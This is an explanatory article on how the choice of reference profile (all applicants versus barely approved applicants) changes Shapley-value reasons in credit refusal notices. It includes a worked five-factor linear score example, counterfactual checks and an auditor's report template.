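Nair and colleagues also consider using the point on the decision boundary closest to the applicant as the reference. This point represents the smallest change that leads to approval. With a linear model and Euclidean distance, the shortest route to the boundary always runs in the same direction, and each feature's share of the gap is its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights. Every refused applicant would therefore get the same reasons in the same order. Someone with excellent card utilisation and a dozen late payments might be told that utilisation was the main problem. The average of people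 who barely passed avoids this because it doesn't change from one applicant to the next.

The division of joint effects is harder to justify. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and enquiries add 2.5 independently. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally between history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove the whole 4. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

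Ranking factors by their individual effects wouldn't solve the problem either. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, that ranking would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. In their example, a notice with four reasons would name all the factors, so the conflict matters most when a model has many factors or the lender prefers a very short list. An auditor can look for the conflict by checking whether changing any unnamed factor alone would lower the score more than changing a named one alone.

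### One applicant and two references

Suppose the bank uses a linear risk score with five factors, each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, with higher values meaning more risk. The bank refuses anyone with a score above 2.6. People who barely passed have scores at or slightly below 2.6, and their average profile has a score of 2.53. The applicant's score is 4.95.

| Factor | Weight | Applicant | Barely approved | Attribution against all applicants | Attribution against barely approved |
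|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| card utilisation | 1.0 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.00 (40%) | 0.40 (17%) |
| late payments | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.20 (24%) | 1.04 (43%) |
| low income | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 (12%) | 0.12 (5%) |
| short history | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.00 (20%) | 0.80 (33%) |
| enquiries | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 (3%) | 0.06 (2%) |
| **Total** | | | | **4.95** | **2.42** |

The average applicant has a value of zero on every factor. Card utilisation and late payments account for 65% of the gap between a refused applicant and this average. When the refused applicant is instead compared with people who barely passed, late payments and a short credit history account for 76% of the gap. Utilisation drops from first to third because people who barely passed also use most of their credit limits.

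The second explanation is sparser, with an effective number of 3.6 features instead of 4.0, but it explains a smaller gap. Each set of attributions is correct for its own reference. A bank that names only two factors therefore has to choose which comparison to base the notice on.

The lender could avoid choosing between the references by naming three reasons. Utilisation, late payments and short history are the top three against either reference, and together they account for 85% of the gap in one case and 93% in the other. This seems the best notice for this applicant because it gives fewer than four reasons and includes a factor that would rank first under one of the CFPB's own examples.

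### What happens when the named factors change

An applicant who reads "late payments and short history" may conclude that fixing these would lead to approval. The bank can check this by changing the two values and recalculating the score.

| Factors changed | Score with the barely approved values | Score with the all-applicant averages |
|---|---|---|
| late payments, short history | 3.11, refusal | 2.75, refusal |
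| card utilisation, late payments | 3.51, refusal | 1.75, approval |
| late payments, short history, card utilisation | 2.71, refusal | 0.75, approval |
| the same three and low income | 2.59, approval | 0.15, approval |

Moving late payments and history to the values of people who barely passed lowers the score by 1.84 points to 3.11, which is still a refusal. Moving all three named factors is not enough either. The applicant is 2.35 points over the limit, which is 97% of the 2.42-point gap to the reference, so the changes have to close almost the whole gap. The same will happen to most applicants whose reference lies close to the limit.

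Holding the named factors fixed has the opposite problem, because every pair of factors passes this test. The barely approved profile is only 0.07 points below the limit, so giving it the applicant's late payments and history produces a refusal, with a score of 4.37. Any of the other nine pairs would also produce a refusal, and so would the income value alone. Passing the test is therefore no evidence for the pair that the bank named.

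Near the threshold, the size of the change in the score is therefore more informative than the verdict. For a linear score, though, the features with the largest attributions always produce the largest change against the same reference, so the comparison only checks the arithmetic. With a neural network or a tree ensemble, the comparison can reveal interactions that are not visible in the attributions.

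The applicant could also move a factor to a value that isn't in the table. Reducing utilisation alone from 2 to −0.35, slightly better than average, would bring the score down to 2.6. No other factor could do this with so small a change, yet the two-factor list omits utilisation. The bank should therefore not present the reasons as instructions. If it wants to advise applicants how to qualify, it should calculate that separately, and only for factors they can change, which excludes the length of their credit history in the short term.

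### What an auditor should see

An auditor needs more than the names of the factors, because many different calculations could have produced the same notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that attributions can add up exactly to the gap even if the reference was inappropriate.

The auditor also needs to know how precisely the bank estimated the reference. Suppose the bank averaged 100 people who barely passed, and each factor has a standard deviation of 1 among them. The standard error of each attribution is then a tenth of the factor's weight. To name exactly three factors, the bank has to distinguish utilisation, at 0.40, from income, at 0.12. If the two estimates vary independently, the difference is 2.4 standard errors. But people who barely passed have almost the same total score, so those with higher utilisation tend to have lower values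 elsewhere. In the worst case, the difference is only 1.75 standard errors, below the usual requirement of 1.96. With 400 people, it would be at least 3.5 standard errors.

Widening the band of scores that count as "slightly above" passing would supply more references, but they would be less typical of the threshold. The CFPB doesn't define the band, so the bank should choose it before looking at any explanations. For a non-linear model, it is also better to calculate the attributions against each reference and average the results than to use one average profile, which may not resemble any real customer.

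A completed report for this applicant could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | score 4.95, limit 2.6, refused by the model without human review |
| Reference | 400 approved applicants with scores from 2.4 to 2.6, average score 2.53; band fixed in advance |
| Method | exact marginal Shapley values, no limit on the number of features |
| Prediction gap | 2.42, of which 2.35 is above the limit |
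| All attributions | late payments 1.04, short history 0.80, card utilisation 0.40, low income 0.12, enquiries 0.06 |
| Sparsity | top three hold 93%; effective number of features 3.6 out of 5 |
| Uncertainty | standard errors from 0.015 to 0.05; third and fourth factors at least 3.5 standard errors apart |
| Second reference | all applicants: same three factors on top, in a different order |
| Changing the named factors | score falls to 2.71, still a refusal; no other set of three lowers it as much |
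| Holding the named factors | score 4.77 with the other two at reference values, a refusal; every other set of three also gives a refusal |
| Reasons in the notice | late payments, length of credit history, card utilisation |
| Causal caveat | the factors account for the score; the report does not show that changing them would make the applicant more likely to repay |

The last entry matters if the bank wants to use the explanation for more than the notice. An applicant who moves card debt to a loan from a relative lowers their utilisation and their score, but they still owe the same amount.

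Most of these entries can be generated automatically for every refusal. The auditor can then count how often the two references produce different top reasons and how often an unnamed factor would have changed the score more than a named one, and begin by reading the notices where either occurs.
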